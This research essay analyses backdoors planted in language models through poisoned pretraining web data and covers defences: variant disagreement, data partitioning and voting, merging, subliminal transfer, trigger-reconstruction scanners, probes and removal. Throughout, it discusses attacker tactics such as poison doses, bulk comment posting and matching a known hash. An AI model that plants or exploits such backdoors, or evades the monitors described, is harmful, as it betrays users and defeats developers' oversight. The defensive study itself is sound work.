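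The strong claim therefore holds for a durable, reliable backdoor whose trigger reaches every variant and whose payload suits both the reviewer's role and the agent's. Some safety researchers similarly worry that classifiers built on the same base as the models they screen could be compromised along with them. The strong claim does not hold for backdoors in general, because some post-training recipes erase the payload and leave the developer with a clean model to compare against.

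### Disagreement between variants as an alarm

If some variants keep the backdoor and others lose it, they will respond differently when the trigger appears. If each of five variants independently keeps the backdoor with probability s, and at least one does keep it, the chance that at least one other is clean is 41% for s = 0.9, 97% for s = 0.5, and almost 100% for s = 0.1. Correlated survival lowers these figures, and they fall to zero if the backdoor always survives in either all variants or none.

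The payload probably affects how often some variants lose a backdoor while others keep it. Post-training recipes differ a good deal in how much safety data they contain, so a backdoor for complying with harmful requests might disappear from a variant with thorough safety training and remain in one trained mainly on maths and code. Clean training against the payload has removed backdoors before, as when Souly and colleagues trained away the switch to German. Variants are less likely to differ when the payload is a fixed command, because nothing in an ordinary recipe would make one variant unlearn it and another keep it.

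Disagreement among variants is useful only if the system responds to it well. If four variants carry the backdoor and one does not, a majority vote overrules the clean variant and runs the attacker's command. A rule that stops whenever any variant objects would prevent this attack, but it would also produce more false alarms. If four reviewers each wrongly objected to 1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, the system would stop about 4% of those actions. For an agent that takes hundreds of actions a day, a person would have to review several cases daily. People who see mostly false alarms tend to start approving them without much thought.

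Variants also disagree for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. Different constitutions are supposed to produce different judgements, and two competent agents often write different commands for the same task, so comparing raw outputs would flag too many harmless differences. Asking each variant whether a proposed action is acceptable should give a cleaner signal. A command that one variant labels routine and another labels an attack would stand out. How well this works for inherited backdoors is an open question, since the experiments described here measured each model separately.

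The variants behave alike on ordinary inputs whether or not they carry the backdoor, so comparing them before release would probably show nothing. The comparison can reveal the backdoor only once the trigger appears, which may be during the attack itself. The developer must therefore run several variants on the same live request and hold the action until they have all responded, which multiplies the computation needed for each action. Serving different customers with different variants isn't enough, because an attack that needs only one harmful response could succeed before anyone compared the variants' responses.

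A variant that seems to have lost the backdoor may not be entirely clean. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, PPO on clean preference data made a backdoor planted during SFT seem to vanish. Poisoning only the PPO preference data also had little effect, even when 5% of the pairs were poisoned. When the researchers poisoned both the SFT data and the preference data, the backdoor came back. They conclude that clean preference training deactivates such a backdoor without eliminating it. A developer's apparently clean variant could therefore be easier to corrupt later than a model that never had the backdoor, for instance if a customer fine-tunes it on data from an unreliable source.

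That result concerns a backdoor from SFT, and an attacker would need access to two stages of training. In the meantime, the honest variant is still useful if it flags a triggered action, whether the backdoor is gone or only dormant.

### Faults that varied recipes still catch

Even on a shared base, varied recipes guard against faults that begin in post-training. For a rough estimate of the benefit, suppose each recipe has an independent 5% chance of introducing a serious fault, and keep c = 1% and s = 0.9 for the backdoor. A single model would then have a 5.9% chance of being faulty from either source. The chance that at least three of five variants are faulty is about 1.1%. Faults from the recipes account for only about 0.1 percentage points of that, and the poisoned base accounts for the rest.

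| Source of the fault | One model | At least three of five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned base only | 0.9% | 0.99% |
| Recipe faults only | 5.0% | 0.12% |
| Either | 5.9% | 1.1% |

In this example, varied post-training removes about four fifths of the total risk but doesn't reduce the part that comes from the base model. Adding more variants would hardly help, because the total can't fall much below the 1% chance that the base is poisoned. To reduce the risk further, a developer would have to make poisoning less likely, find the backdoor, or use post-training recipes that remove it.

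The split depends on the assumed figures. If recipe faults were rarer than poisoned bases, varied post-training would help very little. If c were one in 100,000, the shared base would hardly matter next to the recipes. The recipe faults are also unlikely to be fully independent, for the reasons Dung and Mai give, so 0.12% is optimistic. For example, five teams that use the same feedback model to score responses could all train their variants to exploit the same flaw in it, even without an attacker.

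## Whether separate bases and separate data restore independence

A developer worried about a poisoned base could pretrain a separate base for each variant. In the earlier example, this cut the chance that all five variants are compromised from 0.59% to about 6 in 100 billion. But the calculation assumed that the bases are poisoned independently of one another, which is doubtful if the developer trains them all on the same web pages.

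### A second run on the same crawl

Common Crawl supplies nearly all the documents in Dolma 3, and Graf and colleagues report that it supplies every document in DCLM and FineWeb, two other public corpora. Base models from different developers may therefore learn from the same planted comments.

Developers filter the crawl differently, so one may drop a poisoned page that another keeps. This does little to stop an attacker who posts in bulk. If two developers' filters each let through 0.13% of poisoned pages, an attacker who posts 190,000 pages gets about 250 into each corpus, give or take 16, even if no page appears in both. Different filters help only if one catches this kind of poison much more often than the other.

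Changing the random seed doesn't remove the poison either. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 or 500 poisoned documents produced the gibberish backdoor with every seed and at every model size. With 500, the backdoor appeared at about the same point in every run. There is less evidence on whether changing the architecture helps. The switch to German worked in Pythia, a separate public model family, but that was a different attack, and Pythia is a transformer, like nearly every large language model.

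The random seed matters more when a backdoor is less reliable, like the one in Hu and colleagues' command-line agents. A second run on the same data with a different seed might therefore weaken or strengthen such a backdoor.

If all five bases learn the backdoor whenever the crawl contains enough poison, the chance of total failure goes back to 0.59%, the same as with one shared base. If only a tenth of the 1% risk comes from data that all five bases share, the chance of total failure is still at least 0.059%, about 10 million times the figure for independent bases.

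### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The bases therefore need different data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) showed how to split a training set so that a limited amount of poison provably cannot change a prediction. A hash function computes a number from each example's content, and that number determines which of k parts the example goes into. The developer trains one model on each part, runs all k models on each input, and returns the most common answer.

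An example's part depends only on its own content, so adding a poisoned example cannot move any other example. It changes one part, and therefore one model and at most one vote. If the leading answer gets n₁ votes and the runner-up gets n₂, the result is certain to stay the same as long as the number of poisoned examples is no more than

⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. (If the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up, n₂ counts as one higher.)

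Suppose five models judge whether a command is harmful, and all five say it is. The formula gives ⌊5/2⌋ = 2. Two poisoned examples can corrupt at most two models, which leaves a vote of 3 to 2 for the right answer, but a third poisoned example could reverse the result. With a vote of 4 to 1, the guarantee would cover one poisoned example, and at 3 to 2 it would cover none. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts of the training data.

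According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't fool clean models by itself.

With k parts, the guarantee can never exceed k/2 poisoned examples, so strong protection needs many parts, which leaves each model less data to learn from. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi used 1,200 parts. The vote was right 95.85% of the time, and for half the test images it could withstand at least 448 inserted or deleted examples. On a harder task, sorting 50,000 small photographs into ten classes, accuracy with 50 parts was 70.16% and the median guarantee covered nine changes. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 55.65%, and the median guarantee fell to five because the weaker models disagreed more often.

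Bagging, an older method, gives each model its own random sample of the whole dataset, so one poisoned example can reach several models, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Levine and Feizi report that its median guarantees were smaller on both image datasets. Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), gives stronger guarantees than the simple split by reusing each example in several models in a structured way. Such gains may be limited, because *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partitioning with the most data-efficient models already comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

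### Voting over free text

Classifiers choose from a short list of answers, but two language models rarely write the same paragraph. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so a vote on whole responses would usually have no winner. If the models vote on one token at a time instead, a token that the attacker changes early on affects everything after it.

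In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token and then continue from the agreed text. They distinguish two guarantees. "Stability" means the poison cannot change any token, while "validity" means it cannot produce a particular harmful output, although it may still change the wording. Validity is usually the guarantee that matters for an agent, since a change in wording can be harmless.

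In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The tool chosen by a vote among the models was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. In the median case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. Running all 500 models in turn on one processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

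Longer text was harder to protect. With the preference data split into 20 parts and plain voting, the stable opening of an OLMo model's responses averaged about six tokens when one example was altered, and only half a token when nine were.

The same 20-part split did better against an actual attack than these guarantees suggest. The attack altered 10% of the preference data to make models bring up a chosen subject. When that subject was Tesla, the attack worked in 48.9% of tests of a single OLMo model, but in only 5.7% of tests of the vote among models trained on the separate parts. If the split was random, every part contained poison, so the guarantee did not cover this attack. The vote may have resisted it because each part had too few poisoned examples, or because most of the models were affected but seldom agreed on the unwanted token.

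The models in all of these tests started from the same pretrained base, so a backdoor in the base would have reached every voter. To protect against poisoned pretraining data, a developer would have to split the pretraining corpus, and these tests don't show how well that would work.

### 250 documents in five parts

The formal guarantee assumes that a single poisoned example can take over a model. When the data is split into five parts, the guarantee covers at most two poisoned documents, which is almost useless against someone posting hundreds. But a real attack may need far more than one document per model. One hundred poisoned documents failed to install the gibberish backdoor at any model size, so a split could work by leaving too few in each part to install a backdoor.

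If 250 documents fall at random into five parts, each part gets about 50. The standard deviation is √(250 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 6, so a part with 100 would be about eight standard deviations above the average. On this evidence, none of the five models would learn the backdoor, although a single model trained on the whole corpus would.

This is an inference from one attack, and no one has tested it. Another payload or training setup might need fewer documents, and the attacker can also post more of them.

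| Poisoned documents in the corpus | Attempts needed at 0.13% inclusion | Average in each of five parts | Likely result for the gibberish backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 190,000 | 50 | No model learns it |
| 500 | 380,000 | 100 | Unclear, since some parts would have slightly more than 100 |
| 1,250 | 960,000 | 250 | All five models learn it |

Random splitting therefore means the attacker needs about five times as much poison, but it doesn't make the five models fail independently. It spreads the poison so evenly that they will probably all escape or all be compromised. Trying to poison 960,000 pages is also just within the range that Graf and colleagues consider feasible for automated commenting, although the comments they studied are much shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment.

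An attacker who knows the hash function could adjust the wording of each document until it falls in a chosen part. The attacker could then win a majority vote with 750 documents, 250 in each of three parts, instead of 1,250. The developer should therefore keep the hash function secret, for example by mixing a private key into it.

### Splitting by source or date

If a developer splits the training data among five models by source, keeping each website's pages together, poison from a single site can reach only one model. The other four outvote it, even if the site has 100,000 poisoned pages. But 250 poisoned documents on that site would be enough to compromise the one model, whereas a random split would probably protect all five by spreading those documents among them. A random split might therefore be better for a system in which a single compromised model can do serious damage.

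This method also works poorly against poisoned comments, because an attacker who comments on thousands of unrelated sites puts some poison in every part of the data, much as a random split would.

A split by date defends better against that attack, because a page archived in 2020 cannot contain a comment posted in 2026. A model trained only on older crawls would be safe from any later campaign. The models trained on newer crawls might all contain the poison, since a comment that stays online can appear in successive crawls. The model trained on older crawls would also lack information about recent events and software, which would often explain its disagreements with the others.

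The closest experiment on separate sources used fine-tuning data. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate model on each source's data, combined the models' predictions to write new training examples, and trained a fresh model on those examples. One of their rules for combining predictions gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. A single clean model can therefore block a payload to which it gives a very low probability.

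In one test, two sources taught the model to end responses with a joke, but each also taught it to begin with a different unwanted word. The final model ended with the joke in 94.1% of 320 responses and never began with either word. But requiring every model to agree also removes useful skills that one source lacks. When only three of four sources taught the joke, it disappeared completely. Requiring only three models to agree restored it in 104 of 128 responses.

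The weaker rule is also easier to defeat. Narang and colleagues gave four models the same useful task and added bad medical advice to some of their data. Under the three-model rule, the system gave bad advice in 1 of 80 responses when one model had the bad data, 13 when two did, and 36 when three did. They warn that one actor posing as several sources could create false agreement in the same way. This would be easy on the open web, where anyone can register many sites.

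All of these models also shared a base. A backdoor in that base would probably have been in every model, so there would have been no clean model to block it. Another rule uses the base model's probabilities when the fine-tuned models disagree about the direction of a change. If the base were poisoned, this rule could restore the backdoor in cases where some of the fine-tuned models had lost it.

### Why merging needs members without the backdoor

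A developer can average the weights of several models into one model instead of running them all and counting votes. Arora, He and colleagues (2024) tested this defence in *Here's a Free Lunch*. They fine-tuned five copies of BERT to judge the sentiment of film reviews and planted a different backdoor in each. They merged each copy with one clean model, and also merged all five together. The table shows how often each trigger produced the attacker's answer.

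| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Merged with one clean model | Five backdoored models merged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| A fixed sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| A sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Chosen synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of the attacker's answer | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 41.4% |

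The last column is above zero because a clean model sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake. Merging five backdoored models worked better than merging one backdoored model with one clean model, because each backdoor was then in only one of five models instead of one of two.

This doesn't help with a backdoor that the members share. Write the weights of variant i as W_base + δᵢ, where δᵢ is the change made by its post-training. The average of n variants is

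W_base + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

Merging n variants by averaging their weights divides each variant's own changes by n but leaves the shared base weights unchanged. If a backdoor in the base survives every post-training recipe, it will probably survive the merge. If one of five recipes removed it, the merge would keep only a fifth of that correction.

Merging models with different bases would avoid inheriting a backdoor from a shared base, but simple averaging generally doesn't work on models that were pretrained separately, because the same skill ends up in different neurons. Arora and colleagues' method needs identical architectures, and their main tests all started from one pretrained BERT. The models easiest to merge are therefore the most likely to share a backdoor from pretraining. Even with fine-tuning data, Narang and colleagues found that merging kept more of the unwanted behaviour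 than their own method, which relies on agreement between models.

### Variants that learn from one another's outputs

Developers often train one model on text written by another. The new model can pick up traits of the first that nobody can see in the text. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In one example, a teacher model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The preference passed between models built on the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

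A backdoor can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in French whenever the prompt included a female name. They had this teacher model continue lists of numbers and kept about 90,000 of the answers most characteristic of it. Students from the same base, trained on those answers, replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none of the others. The numbers contained no names and no French, so a filter for the trigger or the payload would have found nothing.

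The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain more information than the text alone. Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million sequences when they used only the text. The rate peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

If a developer has several variants of one base, a variant whose recipe removed a backdoor might therefore get it back by training on a sibling's outputs. Restoring a dormant backdoor might even be easier than teaching a new one, though this experiment didn't test that. Separate bases should reduce the risk, even if both were pretrained on the same crawl. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, training on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions made a Qwen student much better at counting letters but had no effect on a Nemotron student. The protection isn't complete, since the Phantom Transfer attack described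 earlier passed a sentiment to other companies' models.

Researchers seriously disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest. The effect was weak when the added set was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually required the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in training and testing. With matching prompts, one student model mentioned wolves as its favourite animal in 50.4% of responses. With no system prompt in the test, the rate was 12.9%, against a baseline of 8.9%.

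*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning beyond numbers, in eight more kinds of fine-tuning task. When students learned from summaries, a preference for whales passed on almost perfectly, while one for giraffes didn't pass on at all. Those students also used LoRA, as did all the students in the backdoor experiment, so a developer who updates all the weights has less reason to worry. It would still be sensible not to let variants that are meant to check one another write one another's training data.

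### What the extra bases cost

Based on Morrison and colleagues' figures for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, producing five variants, each with as much post-training as Think, would take about 1.6 million GPU-hours if they shared one base and 6.1 million if each had its own, or 3.8 times as much.

A second base might cost a developer about a third as much as the first, because most of the pretraining compute went to experiments and failed runs, and a developer who reuses the same design would not have to repeat most of them. But paying for a second run makes little sense if it uses the same corpus, since both bases would probably learn the same backdoor.

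Splitting one corpus among five models adds little pretraining compute, because each model trains on a fifth of the text. A fifth of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would still give a 32-billion-parameter model about 37 tokens per parameter, above the standard ratio of 20, but the model would be weaker than one trained on everything. Every action that needs a vote would also require running all five models. These are serious drawbacks for a company competing to offer the most capable agent, and an attacker could overcome the protection by posting five times as many comments.

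Downloading another company's open base costs much less than pretraining a second one, and the downloaded model will have different filters and perhaps an earlier cutoff date. But it would probably still share much of its web data with the developer's own base, and it would contain any poison or tampering the other company missed.

A smaller second base might be the best value if it only reviews actions. The developer could train it on licensed books, reference works and old crawls, where a recent attacker has had little chance to plant anything. It would be worse than the main agent at writing software and might miss the harm in a complicated command, but it could not have learned a trigger that someone first posted last year.

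## Finding and removing a backdoor in the base

A backdoor in a shared base can reach every variant, but if a developer repairs the base before the recipes diverge, every variant made afterwards starts without it. In the earlier example, all five variants of a shared base had a 0.59% chance of being compromised. An inspection that caught nine poisoned bases in ten would cut this to 0.059%. With five separate bases, the developer would have to run five inspections.

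Existing variants need more work, because the developer has to repeat their post-training on the repaired base. For Olmo 3 Think, that would take less than a tenth of the compute used for the shared stages.

### Tracing and filtering the data

Provenance records list the source page, crawl date and processing history of each document. If a developer later learns of a poisoning campaign, they can use these records to work out which models trained on the affected pages. Developers can also use the records to set rules based on where text came from instead of what it contains. Hu and colleagues suggest favouring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight.

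Graf and colleagues propose three measures against poisoned comments but tested none of them. A developer could remove comments when extracting text from a page, or filter them separately. The developer could also give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. Finally, the developer could compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat new user text as suspicious. That comparison would miss a comment posted before the first copy was made, and none of these measures would stop attackers who publish poison on their own sites.

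The makers of website software could help too. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, and by default it lets people post without logging in. Requiring an account by default would benefit every developer who trains on the crawl.

Reading a whole corpus with a small classifier takes little compute compared with training a model. *Gaperon* scored 6.5 billion English documents for quality in about 2,800 GPU-hours, while the shared part of the Olmo 3 models' training took 1.12 million. But the *Gaperon* classifier read at most 512 tokens of each document, so it would probably never reach a comment at the bottom of a long page.

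Some quality filters may help an attacker. The Gaperon team mixed 35 questions from standard AI tests into about 100,000 web documents and ranked everything with four classifiers. The classifier behind the DCLM corpus put all 25 of the general-exam and school-maths questions in the top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would make such text about 20 times as common. The team thinks this classifier may favour short questions with direct answers. If so, poison written in that form might also score well when placed on an attacker's own pages, although the experiment included no poison.

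### How much a filter can miss

A filter can miss only a few poisoned documents, because a simple backdoor needs only a few to work. If n poisoned documents reach a filter that catches a share r of them, n(1 − r) remain. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. To leave no more than 100, a filter must catch 60% of 250 documents, 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000, so an attacker can raise the required share by posting more documents.

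Boisvert and colleagues saw this problem in fine-tuning data for agents. They screened the data with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. In the best result, one guardrail caught 69.3% of 1,242 poisoned web-browsing examples that contained injected instructions, with no false alarms. More than 370 poisoned examples remained, and in a separate test 225 had been enough for the backdoor to start working.

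When the poison contained no injected instructions, none of the four guardrails caught more than 8% of it. One guardrail also flagged about half of the clean customer-service examples because they contained addresses and card numbers.

Whether a filter catches the poison also depends on the kind of poison. Zhang and colleagues think a filter for unpredictable text might catch gibberish and a toxicity filter might catch harmful replies. Both filters would probably miss fluent English that repeats a prompt or praises a printer, as well as the plain statements that Hu and colleagues planted.

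False alarms do less damage when filtering training data than at later stages. A developer who wrongly discards 5% of a corpus loses some training text, while wrongly stopping 5% of an agent's actions would make it tiresome to use. Developers can therefore filter fairly aggressively, although Zhang and colleagues warn that broad rules can also erase accounts of marginalised people's experiences. Splitting the filtered corpus among several base models helps further, because each model then gets only a fraction of the poison that the filter missed.

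### Rewriting the training text

Graf and colleagues paraphrased web text before training, which removed nearly all of the gibberish poison but only about a third of the slanted claims. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, May 2026) tested a version of this method that shows the paraphrasing model examples of safe text.

For each training example, their method finds the most similar texts in a harmless collection and gives them to the rewriting model along with safety instructions. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on data containing five kinds of backdoor, then measured how often triggered prompts made the models comply with harmful requests. The table gives averages over all four models and five attacks.

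| Defence | Stage | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with safe examples | Before training | 30.7% |
| Rewriting with safety instructions only | Before training | 40.2% |
| Plain paraphrasing | Before training | 41.0% |
| Penalty for inconsistency between layers (CROW) | During training | 68.6% |
| Checking tokens for signs of a backdoor (CleanGen) | When the model answers | 49.0% |
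| Storing the weights less precisely | After training | 71.5% |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting of any kind, and the safe examples added about 10 points. The examples mattered more against poison without a trigger. In that test, the four models complied with 69% of harmful requests on average after fine-tuning on data that was 2% harmful. Rewriting with safe examples reduced this to 31%, but the original models had complied with only 13%.

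These results are for fine-tuning, where the defender had a good idea of what harmful content looks like. A pretraining attacker may plant text that looks harmless, such as a sentence about which command belongs with which path. There is no obvious reason why safe examples would lead the rewriting model to change such a sentence.

Rewriting a whole pretraining corpus is also a large job. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on. By that rule, an 8-billion-parameter model could rewrite 5.9 trillion tokens with about a sixth of the computation needed to train a 32-billion-parameter model on them, not counting the safe examples. This seems feasible for a large developer, since the K2 Team already trains on more synthetic text than that. But the rewriting model also needs checking, because a backdoor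 in it could affect everything it writes.

### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

If poisoned data gets through, the developer has to look for the backdoor in the trained model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger. The defender needs the model's weights but does not need to know the trigger or the payload in advance.

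The scanner relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Prompting a model with the special markers of its chat format can make it repeat parts of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious strings from this text and tests each one on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and makes the output much less varied, because the payload is fixed. Fragments of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover it exactly.

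According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code produce varying output, and for these the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of the six models. Microsoft itself recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

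There are reasons to expect worse results on a poisoned base model. Microsoft tested backdoors that it had added to existing models by several fine-tuning methods. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the memorisation premise on another backdoor, which makes a model obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

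Pretraining poison could be much rarer in a model's output. At the 0.0005% poison rate that Hu and colleagues tested, a model that repeated its training text in proportion to its frequency would produce poison about once in 200,000 samples. The chat markers may not help either, since a base model may never have learned a chat format.

The scanner's other signs also depend on the type of backdoor. The gibberish payload is different every time, so it should make the output more varied, not less. Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling the trigger did not set off the switch to German in the models they checked, so fragments of the trigger may not work on a poisoned base. However, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words could activate the backdoors it studied. The command-line agents also reacted to paths that were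 not in the poisoned data. A backdoor with a fixed command and a loose trigger is probably the easiest pretraining backdoor for this scanner to find.

Some triggers are not single strings. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one attack that spreads small pieces of the trigger across a conversation and another in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. The second would be a particular problem here, because an inspection of the base could find nothing wrong before post-training activated the backdoor.

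A 2024 competition run by Javier Rando, Florian Tramèr and colleagues tested trigger reconstruction under easier conditions, because participants knew that a backdoor existed and what it did. They received five chat models, each with a different secret trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. The best teams found strings close to the real triggers, partly by comparing the models' internal representations of each token, since training had changed the representations of a trigger's tokens more in one model than in the others. This comparison would not work on variants that inherited the same backdoor from their base, because they would all share the change. The competition also did not measure false alarms, because every model had a backdoor.

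### Reading internal activations and weights

A defender can also look for a backdoor in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. One way is to use a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that they scored a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time.

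The researchers trained some of those probes on general pairs of contrasting statements, which required no knowledge of the trigger. But the score does not measure how often a probe would raise false alarms. If a developer set the threshold so that 1% of normal tasks set off the alarm, an agent handling 10,000 normal tasks would cause about 100 false alarms. A probe also reacts only once the trigger appears, so developers can use it to monitor a deployed variant but not to certify in advance that a base model has no backdoor.

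Halloran and Bhatt cite later work that found this kind of detection brittle and heavily dependent on how much of the data was poisoned. The pruning paper found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation of it resemble that of a harmless one, so a probe trained to recognise harmful requests might also miss those that contain the trigger.

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, studied backdoors that switch a model's language to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Because the researchers already knew the triggers, their result explains how a backdoor works more than it shows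 how to find one.

Comparing two models can make a weak signal clearer. In the Harry Potter test, a score based on differences between models' activations made the one relevant text stand out from the other 511. Comparing a variant with its own base would be a poor way to find an inherited backdoor, because both contain it. A separately pretrained base might be a better reference, but it would also differ in many harmless ways.

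Boisvert and colleagues tested a weight-based detector called Watch the Weights, which failed because of harmless differences. It subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards to find the main directions of change. It then measures how strongly activations line up with those directions on normal data, and flags any task that falls outside the normal range. The defender needs both sets of weights and a representative sample of normal tasks, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

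The detector caught 100% of attacks on both benchmarks, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web-browsing tasks, so it could not distinguish attacks from harmless tasks in web browsing. Boisvert and colleagues blame the normal data used to set the range. For customer service, that data came mostly from a general collection of tool-use examples, so legitimate airline requests looked abnormal. Better data might help, but a developer rarely has a perfect sample of what users will ask. A base poisoned in pretraining also has no clean earlier version to subtract.

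### Removing the backdoor

A developer who has recovered the trigger can train the base model on texts in which ordinary writing follows the trigger. This corrects the backdoor directly. Clean training often fails to correct it because the training examples do not contain the trigger. The developer can then test the retrained model with the real trigger. Going back to an earlier checkpoint is less useful because poisoned web pages are usually scattered throughout pretraining.

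Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger is harder. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved removal in the models tested. This method alters the model's activations, rather than its prompt, until the model behaves badly, then trains it to behave well despite the alteration. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but needs some idea of the payload to know which behaviour to provoke. A defender could plausibly guess that the payload is harmful compliance, but is much less likely to guess one particular command.

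A developer can also try to disable the parts of the model that the backdoor uses. In *LLM Forensics*, switching off certain features suppressed the change of language. But the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response, so switching them off could leave the backdoor working. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes exploiting the internal mechanisms that an unknown backdoor shares with a dummy one.

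A defence that works on one backdoor may not work on another. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning. A defence built for one phase rarely stopped attacks from another, and its success also depended on the model's architecture and earlier safety training. The study did not cover pretraining poisoning, so there is even less reason to assume that methods developed on fine-tuned backdoors will repair a poisoned base.

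A repair is also hard to verify while the trigger is unknown, because a test that turns up no bad behaviour may just have failed to set off the backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training sometimes made a model's bad behaviour more specific to its trigger, which would make a failed repair look successful.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If some standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no scanner is guaranteed to find every backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They considered a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a model.

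One backdoor construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a check to the model so that an input containing a valid signature changes the answer. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input that makes the altered model behave differently from the original. Forging one is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. A tester who can read the model's internals could still notice the check.

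Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model whose first layer consists of randomly chosen features. The company secretly draws these features from a slightly different distribution that includes a backdoor. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

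In both cases, the attacker controls how the model is built. Someone who posts text on the web does not choose the random numbers in training or insert a signature check into the network. To get the same protection, ordinary training on that text would have to produce a precise cryptographic calculation as a side effect of learning to predict words, and the proof gives no reason to think it would. The pretraining backdoors in published experiments are much cruder, and at least some respond to a family of similar triggers.

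The result matters more when a base model comes from an untrusted source or when an insider could alter its checkpoint. Even then, the second construction does not cover today's large language models, and the detectors built by AI agents flagged most of the checkpoints that Zeng and colleagues had edited. A clean scan can therefore lower a developer's estimate of the risk, but it cannot prove that the base has no backdoor.

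### Planting harmless test backdoors

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining runs at several poison rates. This would show which backdoors survive at full scale, where outside researchers cannot afford to experiment. Developers could also use these models to test any scanner fairly, because they would know exactly what it should find.

*Gaperon* shows that planting such backdoors is practical. Its developers trained models on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and planted a switch to French in them alongside the switch to German. The French trigger worked in 91.2% of tests of the smallest model and 99.3% of tests of the largest. The developers also added 130 invented facts to study how models absorb false information. The reported success rates do not cover whether the triggers survive post-training, but the team released fine-tuned versions of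 some models, so other researchers could measure this.

A developer with several variants could learn more from such a test. Suppose the base contained 20 harmless backdoors with different payloads, triggers and doses, and the developer checked for all 20 in each of five variants. If the same few survived in all five, the different post-training recipes would offer little independent protection. If each recipe removed a different set, varying the post-training would protect more than the estimates for highly correlated survival suggest. The test needs only one pretraining run, which the developer was going to pay for anyway.

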